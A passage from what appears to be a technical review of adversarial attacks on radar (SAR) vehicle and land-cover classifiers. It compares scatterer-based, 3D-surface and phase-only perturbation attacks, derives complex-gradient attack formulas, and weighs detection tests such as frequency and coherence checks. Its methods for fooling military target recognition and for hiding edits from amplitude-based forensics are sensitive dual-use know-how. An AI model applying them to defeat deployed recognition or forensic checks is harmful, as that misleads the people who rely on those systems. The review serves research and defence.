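According to Peng and colleagues, Dang and colleagues were the first to use a parametric scattering model in an attack. Their 2021 attack fooled a two-class support vector machine 42% of the time. Peng and colleagues applied the idea to deep networks and ten vehicle classes with their scattering-model-guided attack (SMGAA).

For each image, the search starts from 100 random candidates, each with one to three scatterers. It assigns every scatterer a type from the table above and places it on the vehicle or in its shadow. It then computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the scatterers' parameters and changes those parameters, except the ones that define the type, by steps of random size in the direction of the gradient's sign. If a step fails to raise the loss, the search still keeps it half the time, which helps it escape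 poor local solutions. The search stops after 90 iterations, or earlier if the classifier's confidence in the true class falls below 0.1.

The attack replaces ε with a maximum number of scatterers and a permitted range for each parameter. No scatterer may be stronger than the brightest point in the original image.

Peng and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 measured MSTAR images that all eight of their networks classified correctly. These are the percentages that the attack turned into errors, with full access to each network:

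| Network | One scatterer | Two scatterers | Three scatterers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 67.3 | 87.4 | 93.0 |
| VGG11 | 49.5 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| ResNet50 | 50.2 | 73.2 | 85.3 |
| DenseNet121 | 43.8 | 69.0 | 81.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 39.5 | 62.8 | 74.8 |
| AConvNet | 60.4 | 82.4 | 91.9 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 59.2 | 79.4 | 88.8 |
| SqueezeNet | 59.6 | 83.9 | 92.3 |
| Average | 53.7 | 77.1 | 87.2 |

Peng and colleagues added simulated scatterers to measured images of vehicles and left real-world validation to future work. The attack was much less successful without access to the network being attacked. Three scatterers chosen for one network fooled another 25.7% of the time on average.

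These rates depend heavily on the brightness limit. In a smaller test with one scatterer, the average success rate was 45.6% under the usual cap. Raising the cap by 0.5 dB, about 6% in amplitude, increased the success rate to 69.0%, and raising it by 1.5 dB increased the rate to 79.3%. Peng and colleagues attribute the gain to normalisation, which darkens the rest of the image when there is a new brightest point. A physical budget therefore needs a defensible brightness limit as much as a limit on the number of objects.

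### What the physical constraint costs the attacker

Peng and colleagues also ran pixel attacks with budgets matched to their scatterers. One scatterer keeps 99% of its energy in about 0.7% of the pixels. A version of PGD that could alter that many pixels freely succeeded 65.6% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the scatterer. A version of the speckle-variant attack with the same Euclidean length as the scatterer succeeded 80.0% of the time. With budgets matched to three scatterers, the two pixel attacks reached 80.4% and 85.6%, below the scatterers' 87.2%. Limiting the attacker to scatterers therefore appears to lower the success rate considerably with one scatterer but little with three.

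The usual PGD attack, which caps the change to each pixel, averaged only 42.4% in the one-scatterer comparison, but that figure is misleading because the cap was very small. It was set to the scatterer's mean change over the whole image, which was less than one grey level out of 255 because a scatterer concentrates its change in a few pixels.

Defensive training shows more clearly that the two constraints describe different threats. Peng and colleagues trained AConvNet once on images with adversarial scatterers and once on PGD examples, then attacked both versions and the original:

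| Attack | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, scatterer training | Accuracy, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Training against one attack barely helped against the other, and training against scatterers left the network far more exposed to PGD than before. A defender who expects false objects in the scene therefore gains almost nothing from a network trained to resist small pixel changes. This is a strong practical reason to study scatterers as a separate constraint, even if the simulated scatterers are imperfect.

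### Later attacks changed what may vary

A reflector in the vehicle's shadow receives little illumination and so returns little signal, yet the 2022 search may place a bright scatterer there. When Peng and colleagues mapped where scatterers succeeded, shadowed areas and the sides of the vehicle stood out. Lemeire and colleagues object that the attack is therefore not guaranteed to be physically realisable. Some of the high success rates may depend on positions that a physical constraint should rule out.

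The on-target scatterer attack of 2023 keeps the same scattering model and restricts scatterers to the vehicle. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* gives two reasons besides the lack of illumination: the shadow moves when the radar's direction changes, and objects fixed to a vehicle travel with it. The attack adds a position score to the classifier's loss:

S(x, y) = min( Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ²/2σ²), 0.5 )

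Here dⱼ is the distance from the scatterer to the jth pixel of the vehicle, and σ is 0.4 pixels. The score is flat over the vehicle and starts to fall about half a pixel beyond the centres of its edge pixels. A scatterer can therefore move freely on the vehicle, but if it moves off the vehicle, the gradient directs it back.

The experiment used 100 measured MSTAR images, nine classifiers and simulated scatterers. The on-target attack succeeded significantly more often than the 2022 attack under the position rule. However, the comparison favours the newer method, because the experimenters ran the older search without the rule and then deleted any scatterers that landed off the vehicle. A fairer baseline would restrict the older search to the vehicle from the start.

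*SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) calls scatterer attacks "pseudo physics" because they work on a single static image and do not model the imaging of a moving target. Its own attack uses a three-dimensional vehicle model made of thousands of small facets. It keeps the model's shape fixed and shifts each facet's reflection and scattering coefficients from the vehicle's values towards those of the surrounding ground. This mostly weakens the vehicle's echo, whereas the scatterer attacks add bright points. The ray-tracing simulator RaySAR then computes the image, including multiple bounces and shadowing. RaySAR is not differentiable, so the search estimates gradients by changing the coefficients slightly and rendering the images again.

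The whole experiment was simulated, including the images used to train the classifiers, which scored 100% on clean simulated test images. Against ResNet50, with 36 views of each vehicle, the attack succeeded on every view of the BRDM-2, 83% of the T72 views and none of the BTR-60 views. The attack had to use one set of altered coefficients for all directions, a stricter requirement than choosing new scatterers for each image. For the T72, the success rate averaged over ten classifiers was 84.17% at azimuths from 0° to 59° and 48.00% from 120° to 179°.

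*Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* (2026) returns to scattering centres and narrows the search to their positions and amplitudes. It extracts a mask of the vehicle by thresholding the image and cleaning up the result, then searches within that mask. The search uses differential evolution, which combines and selects candidate solutions without needing a gradient. The sensor's dynamic range, the span between the weakest and strongest signals it can record, limits the amplitudes. A simulation of the radar echoes then checks whether the perturbation remains effective and physically consistent after imaging. The attack's success rate averaged 35.81% over ten networks, some convolutional and some transformers.

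| Attack | What may change | What was simulated | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering model guided (2022) | Parameters of one to three scatterers on the vehicle or in its shadow | Scatterers, added to measured images | 53.7%, 77.1% and 87.2% on average |
| On-target (2023) | Parameters of one to three scatterers on the vehicle | Scatterers, added to measured images | Higher than the 2022 attack under the position rule |
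| 3D surface parameters (2024) | Reflection and scattering coefficients of the vehicle's surface | Every image, clean or attacked | 0% to 100% on ResNet50, depending on the vehicle |
| Amplitude modulation (2026) | Positions and amplitudes of scattering centres on the vehicle | Scattering centres and a check of the radar echoes | 35.81% on average |

The rates cannot be ranked because the networks, images and permitted changes differ. Tighter constraints could plausibly explain part of the fall from 87.2% to 35.81%, but only a test on the same networks and images could establish this. None of the four studies reports altering a real vehicle and imaging it with a radar. Lemeire and colleagues, reviewing the field in 2025, found no validated flight test of any physical attack on SAR recognition.

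### A consistent response may have no object behind it

A set of scattering parameters can satisfy the equation without describing an object that anyone could build. The attacks treat amplitude and length as separate variables, but the geometry of a real object ties them together. *Intrinsic Scatterer Representation for Forward Scattering Modeling of Complex Radar Targets* (2026) derives a dihedral's position and length from the line where its two plates meet, and takes its height from the smaller plate. How strongly the dihedral scatters also depends on the viewing geometry. An attacker may pick a high amplitude and a short length that no dihedral of an allowed size can produce together.

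Researchers who model known targets work in the opposite direction. *Multi-Level Heterogeneous Knowledge Transfer Network on Forward Scattering Center Model* (2025) starts from an object's geometry and traces rays through it. Adding up the rays from one source gives the source's amplitude, and the extent over which they scatter in phase gives its length. Parameters computed this way therefore correspond to a specified object. An attack could also search over shapes and compute their parameters, although each step would take far more computation.

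The dynamic-range limit does not close this gap, because it ensures only that the sensor could record the amplitude. If the radar can record very strong returns, the limit might allow one far stronger than any object on the vehicle could produce. A limit on the object's size and material would be closer to the attacker's real constraint.

The three-dimensional attack avoids impossible shapes but may require impossible materials. The vehicle model can have tens or even hundreds of thousands of facets, so the search may adjust more coefficients than the image has pixels. Some combinations of coefficients may not match any real material, and a real surface may not be able to change its properties from one facet to the next. Lemeire and colleagues add that RaySAR needs material-property data, which are scarce.

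Viewing angle also limits an attack. The 2022 search keeps every distributed scatterer's orientation within about 1.5° of the centre of the radar's view. A long scatterer that is bright in one image could lose most of its return a few degrees away. Lemeire and colleagues criticise earlier physical attacks for assuming that the attacker knows the radar's viewing angles and can point the reflectors perfectly. A success rate computed image by image, with new scatterers each time, therefore combines results from many different arrangements, each seen from its most favourable direction.

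### Interference and speckle missing from the simulation

Peng and colleagues treat adding the scatterer's image to the vehicle's image as equivalent to adding the two signals. This is true for complex images, but their attack adds the scatterer's amplitudes to an amplitude image, which ignores interference between the signals.

Suppose a vehicle pixel and a scatterer both have amplitude 0.5. The attack always adds the two amplitudes, which is correct only when the signals are in phase, so it sets the pixel to 1.0. A radar would record anything from 0 to 1.0, depending on the relative phase, with an average of 0.64 if all phases are equally likely. The error is much smaller on a background pixel of amplitude 0.05, which the attack sets to 0.55 and a radar would record as between 0.45 and 0.55.

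Confining scatterers to the vehicle therefore fixes the lack of illumination but aggravates the error from adding amplitudes. Adding amplitudes is nearly accurate in the unlit shadow, but can be badly wrong on the vehicle's bright parts. The on-target attack has this problem because it also adds its scatterers to a greyscale image.

The error does not necessarily inflate the success rate. Destructive interference can darken a bright point of the vehicle, which might confuse a classifier as much as a new bright point would, but neither of these two attacks uses it. An amplitude image does not show whether the interference will be constructive or destructive. A better test would use MSTAR's complex images, adding the complex response before detection and reporting how often the attack succeeds over all relative phases.

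Even adding complex values is approximate, as Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. A new object can block part of the vehicle, and the signal can bounce between the two before it returns. Ray tracing can follow such paths, which is an advantage of the three-dimensional attack. But the reflection formulas in *SAR-AE-SFP* give intensities without phase, so they do not determine how the separate returns interfere.

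A real object would also appear in a new image, often with new speckle around it. The 2022 and 2023 attacks are tested on the same image used in the search, with every other echo unchanged. A strong, steady scatterer would vary little between passes, but the classifier's decision also depends on the surrounding pixels. The noise and filter tests by Peng and colleagues alter the finished image and do not simulate another pass.

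## The case for perturbing complex data, including phase alone

Adding a scatterer's amplitude to a pixel's amplitude can give the wrong result because it leaves out their relative phase. A classifier that receives single-look complex images has that phase, and so does an attacker who can open the file. Such files are easy to obtain. For example, the public *Sentinel-1C Single Look Complex product* contains samples with real and imaginary parts that preserve the phase, according to its catalogue entry. The ship recogniser *CVGG-Net* (2023) takes complex pixels as input because its designers consider phase crucial for accuracy.

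Each complex pixel has an amplitude and a phase, and an amplitude attack changes only the amplitude. If a complex-valued or two-channel classifier withstands that attack, the tester still doesn't know how it responds to changes in phase. Proponents of complex-domain testing therefore limit the change to the complex pixel itself, and then examine phase and amplitude separately.

Eilers, Duhme and Jiang developed this approach in *Perturbing the Phase*, a February 2026 preprint that the University of Münster lists as submitted or under review. They know of no earlier study that compared real and complex networks under attack on complex inputs, or that examined phase perturbations of such inputs. Zhang and Xiong (2024) had already attacked complex-valued SAR classifiers, however. In *Plural Adversarial Sample Generation Method for SAR-ATR System*, they trained a generative network with complex-valued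 modules that succeeded 87.841% of the time when any wrong class would do and 76.338% when the attacker wanted a particular one. Those rates don't measure how much of the damage came from phase.

### A disc around each pixel

The complex version of the limit on the largest change is

‖δ‖∞ = maxⱼ |δⱼ| ≤ ε

where |δⱼ| is the modulus of the complex change to pixel j. On a plane with the real part on one axis and the imaginary part on the other, each perturbed pixel must lie inside a disc of radius ε centred on its original value.

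Ordinary attack software, run on a two-channel classifier, caps the real and imaginary changes separately, so the permitted region is a square with sides of 2ε instead of a disc. The square's area is 27% larger than the disc's, and its corners are 1.41ε from the centre. Two studies that both use ε = 0.01 may therefore have tested different limits. The Euclidean norm avoids this problem because the squared real and imaginary changes add up to the squared modulus.

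The limit set by the square also depends on the exact distance between the radar and the scene. At 9.6 GHz, moving the whole scene 2 mm farther from the radar shifts every phase by 45°. A change of 1.4ε that pointed into a corner of the square now points along an axis, where the limit is ε, although the scene and the perturbation are physically the same. The disc sets the same limit in every direction, so its limit doesn't depend on the distance.

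Even the disc can count a shared rotation of every phase as a large change, although it only amounts to moving the scene. A tester could ignore the rotation by measuring the distance after the best constant phase correction:

D(z, z′) = min over θ of ‖exp(iθ) z′ − z‖∞

Eilers and colleagues do not use such a correction. It would matter most when comparing two passes, where the constant phase is arbitrary. For an attack within a single file, the plain disc is simpler and, if anything, restricts the attacker too much.

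### How to differentiate a loss with complex inputs

Gradient attacks need the direction in which the loss J rises fastest. The loss is a real number, and a real-valued function of a complex variable has no ordinary complex derivative across a region unless it is constant there. Wirtinger derivatives get round this by treating the real part x and the imaginary part y as separate variables and then combining the results. The one an attacker needs is

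g = ∂J/∂z̄ = ½(∂J/∂x + i ∂J/∂y)

where z̄ is the complex conjugate of z. Take J = |z|² = x² + y² as an example. The two partial derivatives are 2x and 2y, so g = x + iy = z. The derivative points directly away from the origin, which is indeed the direction in which |z|² grows fastest.

For a small change δ to one pixel, the loss changes by approximately

ΔJ ≈ 2|g||δ| cos(φ_δ − φ_g)

where φ_δ and φ_g are the phases of the change and the derivative. The cosine is largest when the phases agree, so the best step within the disc is

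δ = ε · g/|g| = ε exp(iφ_g)

This is the complex form of FGSM. The factor exp(iφ_g) replaces the sign function and reduces to +1 or −1 when the gradient is real. *The Complex Gradient Operator and the CR-Calculus* (2009) proves the general result that, among directions of equal length, the gradient gives the steepest ascent. Designers of complex-valued networks already use the same derivative in training. For example, *Better than Real* (2017), a study of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), moves the weights against the gradient to lower the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and moves the input along the gradient.

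On a two-channel classifier, ordinary FGSM changes a pixel's real and imaginary parts by ε each, so the pixel can move in only four directions. If the gradient's phase is 10°, the ordinary step points at 45°, while the complex step points at 10°.

Wirtinger derivatives also work through layers that have no ordinary complex derivative. *Learning Representations Using Complex-Valued Nets* (2015) describes how to chain them through any mixture of activation functions. For a two-channel network, the attacker combines the two partial derivatives that standard software computes. The same attack with the same ε can therefore run on both complex-valued and two-channel networks.

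The other gradient attacks extend to complex data in the same way. The iterative version takes steps of length α in the direction of exp(iφ_g). If the total change is longer than ε, the attack shrinks it to length ε. Eilers and colleagues define four complex attacks: a single step, a single step from a random starting point, the iterative version, and the iterative version with momentum.

### Changing the phase and leaving the amplitude alone

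A phase attack must also leave every amplitude unchanged. Each pixel must therefore stay on the circle centred on the origin that passes through its original value, as well as inside the disc of radius ε.

Suppose the attacker turns a pixel of amplitude A by an angle ψ. The old and new values form an isosceles triangle with the origin, with two sides of length A and the angle ψ between them. The third side is the distance the pixel has moved:

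|z′ − z| = 2A |sin(ψ/2)|

This distance can never exceed 2A, which is the diameter of the circle. If 2A ≤ ε, the whole circle lies inside the disc and the phase is free. Otherwise, solving for the angle gives

|ψ| ≤ 2 arcsin(ε/(2A))

For bright pixels this is close to ε/A radians. With ε = 0.01 the limits are:

| Pixel amplitude | Largest phase change | Equivalent movement at 9.6 GHz |
|---|---|---|
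| 0.005 | 180° (free) | 7.8 mm |
| 0.01 | 60° | 2.6 mm |
| 0.05 | 11.5° | 0.50 mm |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.25 mm |
| 0.5 | 1.1° | 0.05 mm |

The limit is therefore loose in shadow and tight on the vehicle's bright points. Receiver noise has a similar effect, since an additive disturbance of fixed size changes the phase of a weak pixel more than that of a strong one. Speckle, however, randomises the phase at every brightness.

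The attacker's freedom depends heavily on how the image is scaled. On single-look ground with a mean amplitude of 0.05, fewer than 1% of pixels are dark enough for a free phase at ε = 0.01. If software scales the image so that one bright reflector reaches 1 and the ground's mean intensity is 40 dB below it, the share is 22%. At 60 dB below, practically every ground pixel has a free phase, so the attacker can completely rewrite the ground's phase pattern with changes that remain tiny in the norm.

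The attacker multiplies the derivative g by the pixel's conjugate z̄ to choose which way to turn the pixel. If the imaginary part of g·z̄ is positive, increasing the phase raises the loss, and if it is negative, decreasing the phase does. Where the phase is restricted, the single-step phase attack turns the pixel as far as allowed in that direction.

For pixels with a free phase, the attack of Eilers and colleagues uses another rule. If the derivative points out of the circle, the attack adds it to the pixel and rescales the result to the original amplitude. If it points into the circle, the pixel moves straight in that direction until it meets the circle again. Neither step is the best available, because under the usual linear approximation the loss on the circle is highest where the pixel's phase equals the derivative's phase, φ_g. When the two phases differ by 120°, for example, the published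 rule turns the pixel by only 60° and gets two thirds of the possible gain. The outward step also depends on the derivative's length, so multiplying the loss by a constant changes the size of the turn. Setting the phase to φ_g would be simpler and stronger, though the difference matters only if many pixels are dark.

The matching magnitude attack keeps the phase and changes the amplitude by at most ε:

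A′ = max(0, A + ε · sign(Re(g z̄)))

The amplitude is kept from going below zero because a negative value would flip the pixel's phase by 180°. With ε = 0.01, a pixel of amplitude 0.1 can end anywhere from 0.09 to 0.11. This is the usual additive limit on an amplitude image, with the original phases unchanged.

For bright pixels, the phase attack can move the value along an arc across the disc of allowed values, and the magnitude attack can move it along a straight line through the disc. Both paths are about 2ε long. If the derivative's direction were unrelated to the pixel's phase, a single step of either attack would produce on average 64% of the unrestricted step's approximate increase in loss. A large difference between the two attacks would therefore come from the network or the search, not from a difference in how far each attack can change the pixel.

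### Phase, magnitude and unrestricted attacks compared

Eilers and colleagues trained real-valued and complex-valued versions of two designs, ResNet and ConvNeXt, on two datasets. One is *S1SLC_CVDL*, a set of complex Sentinel-1 images labelled by land cover, whose creators built it because most labelled SAR datasets provide only amplitudes. The other contains complex-valued prostate MRI scans. They trained each network for up to 50 epochs, stopping early if the validation F1 score, which combines precision and recall, did not improve for 10 epochs. They then divided each network's score under attack by its clean score, so 1 means the attack did not lower the score and 0 means it reduced the score to zero.

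The real-valued networks must also have received the phase in some form, probably as real and imaginary channels, since phase attacks damaged them too. The attacks compared as follows:

| Attack | Single-step versions | Multi-step versions |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Most damage | Less damage than phase attacks; never a score of 0 on the Sentinel-1 data |
| Phase only | Less damage than unrestricted attacks | Most damage; a score of 0 on the Sentinel-1 data whenever ε was 0.01 or more |
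| Magnitude only | Generally the least damage | Generally the least damage |

On the prostate data, the multi-step attacks sometimes reduced the score to 0 at ε = 0.005. Adversarial training with unrestricted attacks also protected the networks against phase and magnitude attacks. This is less surprising than that PGD training failed to protect against scatterers, because all changes made by phase or magnitude attacks lie within the disc used in training.

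These results show that networks trained on complex data can depend strongly on phase. They are weaker evidence about target recognition, because neither dataset contains vehicles and the Sentinel-1 task is land-cover classification. The study also doesn't report what share of pixels had a free phase at each ε. If most of the Sentinel-1 pixels were dark after scaling, a score of 0 at ε = 0.01 may mean that the networks failed only after the attack had rewritten nearly all the phases, which would be less alarming than failure after phase shifts of a few degrees.

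### Why the more restricted attack did better

The unrestricted attack can produce every image that a phase attack can, so if both searches had found their maxima, the loss in the disc would have been at least as high as the loss on the arc. The score counts errors instead of measuring loss, which could account for a small reversal. But this can hardly explain why phase attacks reached a score of 0 on the Sentinel-1 data at every budget from 0.01 upwards while unrestricted attacks never did. The unrestricted search must have missed strong perturbations.

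Eilers and colleagues suggest that the restriction makes the optimiser's task easier. This may be because the complex sign gives every pixel a step of the same length, however weak or unreliable its derivative is. An unrestricted search can use much of that step on amplitude changes that do little lasting damage, whereas a phase search uses all of it for rotation. But the magnitude attack also searches along a single line per pixel and did the least damage, so a simpler search alone does not explain the result. The networks also seem to have been more sensitive to phase than to amplitude.

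The subset argument assumes that both attacks kept to the same total limit. As printed, the iterative formulas project each new image onto a disc centred on the previous image instead of the original. Each step is shorter than ε, so the projection has no effect and the total perturbation could grow with every step. This may be only a notation error, and the published code may enforce the limit correctly. The multi-step phase attack needs the same check, because it is described as repeating the single step, with no formula to limit the total phase change. If the phase changes could accumulate, the phase attack may have won because it had a larger budget.

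An experimenter could settle most of this with little computation by starting the unrestricted search from the phase attack's final image and keeping the version with the highest loss. This would guarantee that the unrestricted attack does at least as well as the phase attack. More steps, several random starts and a range of step sizes would show how much stronger it could get. Until someone does this, the unrestricted curves, including those used to compare real and complex networks, understate the worst case.

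### What could reveal a changed phase

A phase-only attack leaves the amplitude image unchanged, so its SSIM with the original is 1, its LPIPS is 0, and every intensity-based speckle test gives the same result as before. Forensic tools that examine amplitudes, such as the one in *Amplitude SAR Imagery Splicing Localization* (2022), also receive the same input. Eilers and colleagues add that practitioners usually display only the magnitude, and that phase images are so noisy that a change is hard to see even when someone looks at them.

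A histogram of phases is little help in detecting the attack. In fully developed speckle, the phase of a single pixel is uniformly distributed, and it stays uniform after adding any angle that doesn't depend on the original phase. The attacker's angles do depend on the original phase, through the gradient, but rotations of a few degrees can barely change a histogram with wide bins.

Phases of neighbouring pixels are more informative. Nearby pixels share speckle, so their relative phases are not independent, and *Spatial phase coherence and its applications to masking and adaptive neighborhood sizing* (2026) predicts the correlation from the processing settings. If the window has weight W(f) at frequency f within the processed bandwidth and the sampling rate is f_s, the complex correlation at a distance of ℓ samples is

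ρ(ℓ) = ∫ |W(f)|² exp(2πi f ℓ/f_s) df / ∫ |W(f)|² df

The value for a diagonal displacement is the product of the values along range and azimuth. The same study compares this prediction with an estimate from the images, and treats two pixels as sharing no speckle when the predicted |ρ| falls below 0.025.

The correlation grows with oversampling. *Spatial-Spectral Chromatic Coding of Interference Signatures in SAR Imagery* (2025) gives 1.2 as an example of an oversampling factor used in practice. Without a window, this factor makes ρ about 0.19 for adjacent pixels, and MSTAR's zero-padding makes it about 0.42.

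Measuring this correlation directly would detect only strong attacks. Suppose a phase attack with ε = 0.01 rotates the phases of MSTAR ground pixels with a mean amplitude of 0.05 in random directions, each as far as its limit allows. The correlation falls from 0.42 to about 0.40, and this drop is close to the sampling error for a single vehicle image.

A Fourier transform of the complex image gives a much more sensitive test. If the attacker changes each pixel's phase separately, 56% of the change's energy falls at frequencies that MSTAR's processor leaves empty, the same share as when an attacker raises the value of a single complex pixel. In this example, this energy is about 1.8% of the background's total, so it should stand out clearly. The test needs the full complex image, because cropping it to 88 × 88 pixels leaks some genuine energy into the empty frequencies.

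An attacker who knows about the test would try to keep the perturbed image within the permitted frequencies. With MSTAR's padding, this is probably impossible for a pure phase attack, because the processor's samples contain fewer free numbers than there are amplitudes to keep fixed. Once all the amplitudes are fixed, the only continuous change left should be adding the same phase to every pixel. This counting argument is not a proof, and an attacker who also changed the amplitudes slightly could get around this limit.

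An attacker who changes only phase has more freedom when the image is less oversampled. If an image is oversampled by 1.2 along each axis, its spectrum fills 69% of the grid. Keeping the rest empty imposes about 0.61 conditions per pixel, and each pixel has one phase to vary. The attacker therefore keeps about 39% of the freedom to vary phase, so a phase attack could in principle pass the frequency test on such data.

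Frequency-domain detection has worked against other attacks on radar images. *A Two-Step Adversarial Sample Detection Technique for SAR Image Classification* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2024) describes a method that first separates out suspicious images by their frequency content, then checks the rest with two classifiers, only one of which had adversarial training. Together, the steps detected at least 95.73% of adversarial images. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on phase attacks.

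The real and imaginary parts of the data could also help reveal a phase perturbation. *PolMERLIN* (2024) describes a speckle model in which, for a known reflectivity and a real-valued sensor response, the two parts are independent of each other, although each is correlated across neighbouring pixels. A phase change that increases or decreases steadily across the image would correlate the real part of one pixel with the imaginary part of the next. The effects of phase rotations that alternate in direction would cancel out in a test for this correlation.

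A second pass over the same ground allows a comparison with the original phases. Interferometric coherence measures how well two complex images z₁ and z₂ agree over a small area:

γ = |Σ z₁ z̄₂| / √(Σ|z₁|² · Σ|z₂|²)

The coherence between two images is 1 if they differ only by a constant phase and a scale factor. If an attacker rotates the phase of each pixel in one image by its full limit in a random direction, with ε = 0.01, the coherence of ground with mean amplitude 0.05 falls by only 2%. Wind and rain between the passes can easily reduce it more. On ground 40 dB below full scale, coherence falls by 44%, which an analyst would notice in an area that is normally stable. This test needs a second acquisition from nearly the same position, and it works poorly on vehicles that have moved.

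With two polarisations, the defender can check the phase difference between the channels. Perturbing the channels independently changes this difference, but rotating both phases by the same angle preserves it. The brighter channel then limits how far both can be rotated. The check is weaker for Sentinel-1, which usually pairs a co-polarised channel with a cross-polarised one. Over most natural ground these two returns are nearly uncorrelated, so their phase difference is close to random even without an attack. MSTAR has a single polarisation and separate images, so neither this check nor interferometry is possible, and the frequency test is the defender's best option.

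### Whether editing stored phases is a real attack

Ruan and colleagues organised their survey of SAR attacks around the move from digital to physical attacks. Phase attacks are digital, and critics can fairly object that no attacker in the field could carry one out. Rotating the phase of a pixel of amplitude 0.1 by 5.7° would mean moving everything in its cell by a quarter of a millimetre, and the attacker would have to do this separately in thousands of cells. Moving only some of the scatterers in a cell changes how they interfere, so the amplitude changes too. The radar's response then spreads the change over neighbouring pixels. A jammer's signal passes through the same processor and faces the same constraint.

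*Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* simulates the radar echoes to check whether a perturbation survives imaging. No one has done the same for phase attacks. The counting argument suggests that, with MSTAR's processing, a pure phase attack would fail this check before the image reached the classifier.

The objection doesn't apply to an intruder who can edit complex files. The intruder could also change amplitudes, but changing only the phase leaves the image an analyst sees unchanged. A digital signature on each file would expose any edit, so the threat is mainly to users who process files from sources they cannot verify.

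The objection also does not apply to the complex framework as a whole. An attacker can add a scatterer's complex response before detection and use Wirtinger derivatives to adjust the scatterer's position and strength. Amplitude and phase then change together, as they would in a real acquisition, so the attack no longer perturbs phase alone.

A phase attack can also help show what a classifier has learned. Kumar (2026), in *When do complex-valued neural networks help?*, points out that complex inputs alone do not determine whether complex arithmetic improves learning, since the information about the label may lie in amplitude, phase or their combination. On MSTAR, *Magnitude Is All You Need?* found that phase added little or nothing to the accuracy of hybrid models that combined simulated quantum circuits with ordinary network layers, but raised the accuracy of purely quantum models with only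 184 to 224 trainable parameters by as much as 21.65 percentage points. Classifiers with different designs can therefore differ greatly in their exposure to phase attacks, even if they receive the same images.

For uniform ground under fully developed speckle, the phase of a single pixel contains no information about reflectivity, and the processor largely determines the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Small, scattered phase changes should therefore have little effect on a classifier of such ground. If the classifier does respond to them, it has probably learned accidental features of its training data, which would be a flaw even without an attacker.

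Phase errors also occur without an attacker, for example when the processor fails to correct the aircraft's motion. *End-to-End Full Complex-Valued Domain SAR Target Classification Neural Network* reports that a fully complex MSTAR classifier scored 99.42% on test data without phase error and 88.05% with a phase error of 50 radians, or about eight full turns. The two results are therefore weak evidence of how the classifier responds to phase shifts of a few degrees. If the error built up along the flight path, it would also have blurred the image, and some of the lost accuracy would come from changed amplitudes.

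## Whether complex-valued classifiers resist attack better than amplitude classifiers

Amplitude classifiers have an advantage against phase attacks because they never receive the phase and so cannot react to a change in it. Designers of complex-valued networks argue, however, that complex arithmetic represents radar data better and can make a classifier more robust. Studies that compare "real" with "complex" networks often fail to settle the question, because "real" can mean either an amplitude classifier or a two-channel classifier, which does receive the phase.

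### How the three designs process a pixel

For a pixel z = x + iy, an amplitude classifier receives only |z|. The first layer of a two-channel classifier applies an independent real kernel to x and another to y for every output. A complex-valued classifier uses a complex kernel W = U + iV. As *CVGG-Net* sets out, convolving it with the image takes four real convolutions:

W ∗ z = (U ∗ x − V ∗ y) + i(U ∗ y + V ∗ x)

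A two-channel layer with two outputs also has four kernels, but all four can be set independently, whereas the complex layer has only U and V, each used twice. Every such complex layer is therefore a special case of a two-channel layer, and a wide enough two-channel network can compute anything that the complex-valued network can. Any difference in robustness has to come from which functions training finds.

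The shared weights could help against an attacker. At each position in the kernel, the layer multiplies the pair (x, y) by a 2 × 2 matrix. Complex multiplication stretches changes in every direction by the same factor. A free matrix with the same sum of squared weights can stretch one direction by up to 41% more, at which point it reduces the perpendicular direction to zero, and an attacker would choose the direction that stretches most. This advantage holds for one position and one pair of channels, and it may disappear once a layer adds up many of them.

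If every pixel's phase turns by the same angle, complex convolution also turns every output's phase by that angle, but the layers that follow can break this symmetry. *CVGG-Net* uses an activation called CReLU, which sets negative real parts and negative imaginary parts to zero. It leaves 1 + i unchanged, but a half turn makes that value −1 − i, which CReLU sets to zero. The network's pooling layers keep the value for which the product of the real and imaginary parts is largest in absolute size. Between a value of amplitude 1 at a phase of 5° and one of amplitude 0.6 at 45°, this rule keeps the weaker one. If the whole scene moves by a sixteenth of a wavelength, both phases turn by 45° and the rule keeps the stronger one. *CVGG-Net* gives no physical explanation for the rule, and adopts it because it raised accuracy by 0.71 and 0.87 percentage points on two ship datasets.

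Other designs keep the symmetry. Li and colleagues describe a network by Wilmanski and others that applies one complex convolution, takes the modulus of the result and passes it to real-valued layers. If the first layer has no bias term, rotating the phase of every pixel by the same angle does not affect the network, but changing the relative phase of neighbouring pixels still does.

### The immunity of amplitude classifiers

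If a perturbation leaves every amplitude of the focused image unchanged, an amplitude classifier receives the same array and gives the same output. This holds for any perturbation budget and any network, and requires no training.

The guarantee depends on the phase change coming after every step that adds complex values together. Suppose a later step sums two contributions of amplitude 1 that are in phase. The result is 2. If an attacker turns one of them by 60°, the result is

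|1 + exp(iπ/3)| = 2 cos 30° ≈ 1.73

so the amplitude falls by 13% and the intensity by 25%, although neither contribution became weaker. With a turn of 180° the two cancel completely.

Resampling is one such step. Li and colleagues resized all their images, including MSTAR images of 128 × 128 pixels, to 256 × 256. If software interpolates complex pixels and then takes the amplitude, a phase attack on the original pixels affects the result. For a new pixel halfway between two old ones of equal amplitude, the effect is largest where the old phases differ widely. With ε = 0.01 and a phase difference of 90°, rotating two bright pixels in opposite directions changes the interpolated amplitude by about 0.007. With linear interpolation, the change in amplitude cannot exceed ε, because the new value is a weighted average of values that each moved by at most ε. Taking the amplitude before resizing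 avoids the problem.

Focusing offers no such protection. In the MSTAR processing described earlier, each pixel is a weighted sum over 85 × 85 samples, and a point reflector appears bright because its samples add up in phase. With equal weights, shifting the phase of half the samples by 60° lowers the peak by 13%, and shifting it by 180° removes the peak. The total energy stays the same, so the energy lost from the peak moves to other pixels, where it can form false bright points. *An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition* takes this approach by combining a phase-modulated jamming signal with the target's echoes before forming the image, and reports an average success rate of 90.88% on MSTAR.

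The table compares four kinds of change. "Possible" means that the design does not rule out an effect.

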